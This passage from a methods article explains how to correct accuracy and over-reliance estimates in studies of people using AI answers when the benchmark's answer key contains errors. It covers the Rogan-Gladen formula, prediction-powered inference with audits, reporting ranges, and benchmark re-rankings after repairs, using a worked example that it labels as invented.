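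true prevalence = (share testing positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. In a study scored with an answer key, "ill" corresponds to "answered correctly" and "tests positive" to "is marked correct". Sensitivity is then 1 − e, specificity is 1 − eq, and the two formulas are identical.

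The formula's known weaknesses therefore carry over. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate can be negative, which is meaningless. With answer keys, an estimate above 100% is more likely. In the invented study, an AI that matched 60 of the 100 wrong keys scored 96%, which the formula would correct to 107%. The formula doesn't apply here because the AI's errors aren't independent of the key's, and trimming the result to 100% would hide that.

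The correction is also unreliable when its denominator, known as Youden's J, is small. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking and reporting J before trusting a corrected score. J is 0.87 in the invented study, so dividing by it widens the interval by only 15%. On yes-or-no questions with 30% of the keys wrong, J would be 0.4 and the interval would be two and a half times as wide.

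Fiedler also warns that correcting two models' scores with an AI judge's error rates measured on only one model's answers can reverse their ranking, because the judge may grade one model much more accurately than the other. In one of his tests, on biology questions, J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Hidden-truth studies face a milder version of this risk when they use the same e and q for people with and without AI help. In the earlier example where help raised accuracy on the wrongly keyed questions from 30% to 70%, the formula would correct the gain to 17 percentage points, still short of the true 20.

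The team also has to include its uncertainty about e in the corrected result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by simulation, for a classifier that decides whether two reviewers made similar comments. It redraws the sample of papers and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity 10,000 times, and recalculates the result each time. In the invented study, the corrected accuracy is fairly insensitive to e, staying between 78% and 82% for any e between 8% and 12%.

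The correction is less reliable if e measures the wrong thing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) cautions that its estimate of an AI judge's sensitivity counts patterns of failure, whereas the rate to be corrected counts turns of conversation. Teams could easily make a similar mistake if an audit found 15% of questions "faulty" but a third of those were only badly worded. Entering 15% as e, rather than 10%, would turn a true accuracy of 80% into 85%.

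### Unmixing over-reliance

Measured over-reliance is an average over two kinds of AI answer, those that really are wrong and those that the key wrongly marks wrong. If s is the share of apparent AI errors that are correct, then:

true over-reliance = (measured over-reliance − s × acceptance of correct answers) / (1 − s)

With the stronger AI, measured over-reliance is 73%, and 66% of the AI's apparent errors are correct answers. The team can estimate how often participants accept correct answers from the 857 questions on which the AI and the key agree, where the rate is 90%. The formula gives (73 − 66 × 0.9)/34 = 40%, which is the true rate of over-reliance.

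The team has to get s from an audit, and a small audit isn't good enough. Suppose it checks 50 of the 143 apparent errors and finds that the AI was right on 33. The 95% interval for s runs from 53% to 79%, which puts true over-reliance anywhere from about 10% to 54%. (For these 143 questions alone, ignoring any larger pool they represent, the range is 17% to 52%, because the auditors have already seen a third of them.)

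The 90% is also an assumption. People may be less willing to accept correct answers on the wrongly keyed questions, which are probably harder. If they accepted 80% of those answers, the same calculation would give a true over-reliance of 60%. Each percentage point of error in the assumed acceptance rate changes the result by about two points.

Auditing all 143 avoids both difficulties. The team drops the answers that turn out to be correct and counts how many of the remaining 48 answers participants accepted, so it needs no formula. At the pace and pay of GPQA's validators, having two experts check each question would take about 72 hours and cost about $7,000, which seems reasonable for the study's main result.

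The team should also audit a random sample of the 857 questions on which the AI and the key agree, since auditing only the disagreements can't find errors they share. If it checks 150 and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the 857, or about 17 questions, are shared errors. Even 17 would matter, because over-reliance would be 55% if participants had accepted the AI's answers to all of them and 29% if they had accepted none.

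### Combining audited and unaudited questions

For accuracy, unlike over-reliance, a modest random audit can go a long way. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method for combining a small set of trusted labels with a large set of machine predictions. In a hidden-truth study, the marks from the original key can take the place of the predictions:

1. Audit 200 of the 1,000 questions, chosen at random.
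2. Score participants on those 200 with both keys. Suppose they get 145 right under the original key and 160 under the audited one, so that the original understates accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.
3. Score the other 800 with the original key, which gives 72.7%.
4. Add the 7.5 points, which gives 80.2%.

The audited questions show the total effect of the key's mistakes, so the team doesn't need to know e or q, or assume that anyone's errors are independent. But the sample has to be random, since picking suspicious questions would inflate the correction.

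A refinement gives the unaudited questions an adjustable weight, λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out the formula, which for accuracy amounts to:

estimate = audited accuracy + λ × (original-key score on the unaudited questions − original-key score on the audited ones)

A λ of 1 gives the basic method and a λ of 0 ignores the unaudited questions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the best weight and compare the precision of the methods. Their formulas give these margins for the invented study:

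| Method | 95% margin |
| --- | --- |
| 200 audited questions alone | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the 200 | ±5.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±5.0 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.56 | ±4.0 points |

Rogan-Gladen does slightly worse here than using only the audited questions and ignoring the other 800. The best weight gives the precision of an audit nearly twice as large, about 390 questions. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers a planning rule of thumb that the audit can shrink by roughly R², the squared correlation between the original marks and the audited ones. R² is about 0.6 here, so the reduction would approach 60% with unlimited unaudited questions.

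When the audit is very small, the adjustable version can do worse than the audited sample alone, because the team has to estimate the weight from the same few questions. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that it does better only if the correlation exceeds a threshold that depends on the sample's size.

Measuring over-reliance still requires the full audit of disagreements, because a random sample of 200 questions would contain only about ten of the AI's 50 real errors.

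### When a range is the better answer

Sometimes more precise statistics don't help because the missing information isn't a matter of sampling. Nobody may have audited the key, and the questions may no longer be available. *Catching One in Five* describes an extreme case in which an AI judge reported no failures at all, which left nothing to scale up. For less extreme cases, it tabulates the corrected rate under different assumptions. A team that measured 73% over-reliance could do the same:

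| Share of apparent AI errors that are correct | True over-reliance if people accept 80% of those | If 90% | If 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 66% | 56% | 51% |
| 60% | 63% | 48% | 40% |
| 66% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 70% | 57% | 34% | 22% |
| 80% | 46% | 6% | impossible |

True over-reliance is below 73% in every cell, so the team could safely say that its key overstates over-reliance, but not by how much.

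Ranges also work for questions that auditors can't settle. Suppose they confirm that the AI was wrong on 43 questions, and participants accepted 17 of those wrong answers. Another ten questions remain unresolved, and participants accepted the AI's answer on seven of them. If the AI was wrong on only the seven they accepted, the over-reliance rate is 24 out of 50, or 48%. If it was wrong on only the three they rejected, the rate is 17 out of 46, or 37%. The true rate is between 37% and 48%, and readers may find that range more useful than a precise figure that depends on a guess.

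### What to report

Readers need to know how many validators there were and what their raw agreement with the key was before anyone read the official explanation. They also need to know which questions the auditors reviewed, how the team chose those questions, and whether the auditors knew which answer came from the AI. The estimated key error rate should come with an uncertainty interval and a statement of whether it counts badly worded questions.

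Researchers should report the results three times, under the original key, under the repaired key, and under the repaired key without the contested questions. Suppose the invented study has 900 settled questions, 100 of which are wrongly keyed, and 100 contested questions with a majority key. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants split evenly between the two defensible answers on the contested questions. A second group gets the training from the earlier example, so on settled questions it accepts 30% of the AI's wrong answers instead of 40%, and 95% of its right answers instead of 90%. Both groups accept 70% of the AI's answers on contested questions.

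| Result | Original key | Repaired key | Contested questions removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before and after seeing the AI's answer, without training | 39% → 75% | 41% → 84% | 40% → 87% |
| Over-reliance without and with training | 73% → 74% | 54% → 49% | 40% → 30% |

The conclusion that the AI's answers make people more accurate holds under every key, though the size of the gain varies. The conclusion that training reduces over-reliance does not hold under the original key and is clearest when the contested questions are removed. These results are expected values, and a real study would need about 360 decisions on wrong AI answers in each group, or eight participants per question, to reliably detect a drop in over-reliance from 40% to 30%.

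Correcting a benchmark can change how AI models rank, but it doesn't always. When Zhai and colleagues repaired Humanity's Last Exam, none of the seven models they compared overtook another on the full text-only set, though GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first on the questions whose text or answer had changed. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report a change on the full set of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics in which about 5% of the questions were invalid. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after the test was revised.

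Venkat and Anjali compared their original confidence score with two newer ones, using two sets of labels: an AI model's grades, and a strict rule that counted an answer as right only if it returned exactly the reference result. Both newer scores beat the original under either set of labels. Which of the newer scores did better depended on the labels, and sampling error could explain the difference between them in both cases. On this evidence, a team could recommend replacing the original score but couldn't say which newer score to use.
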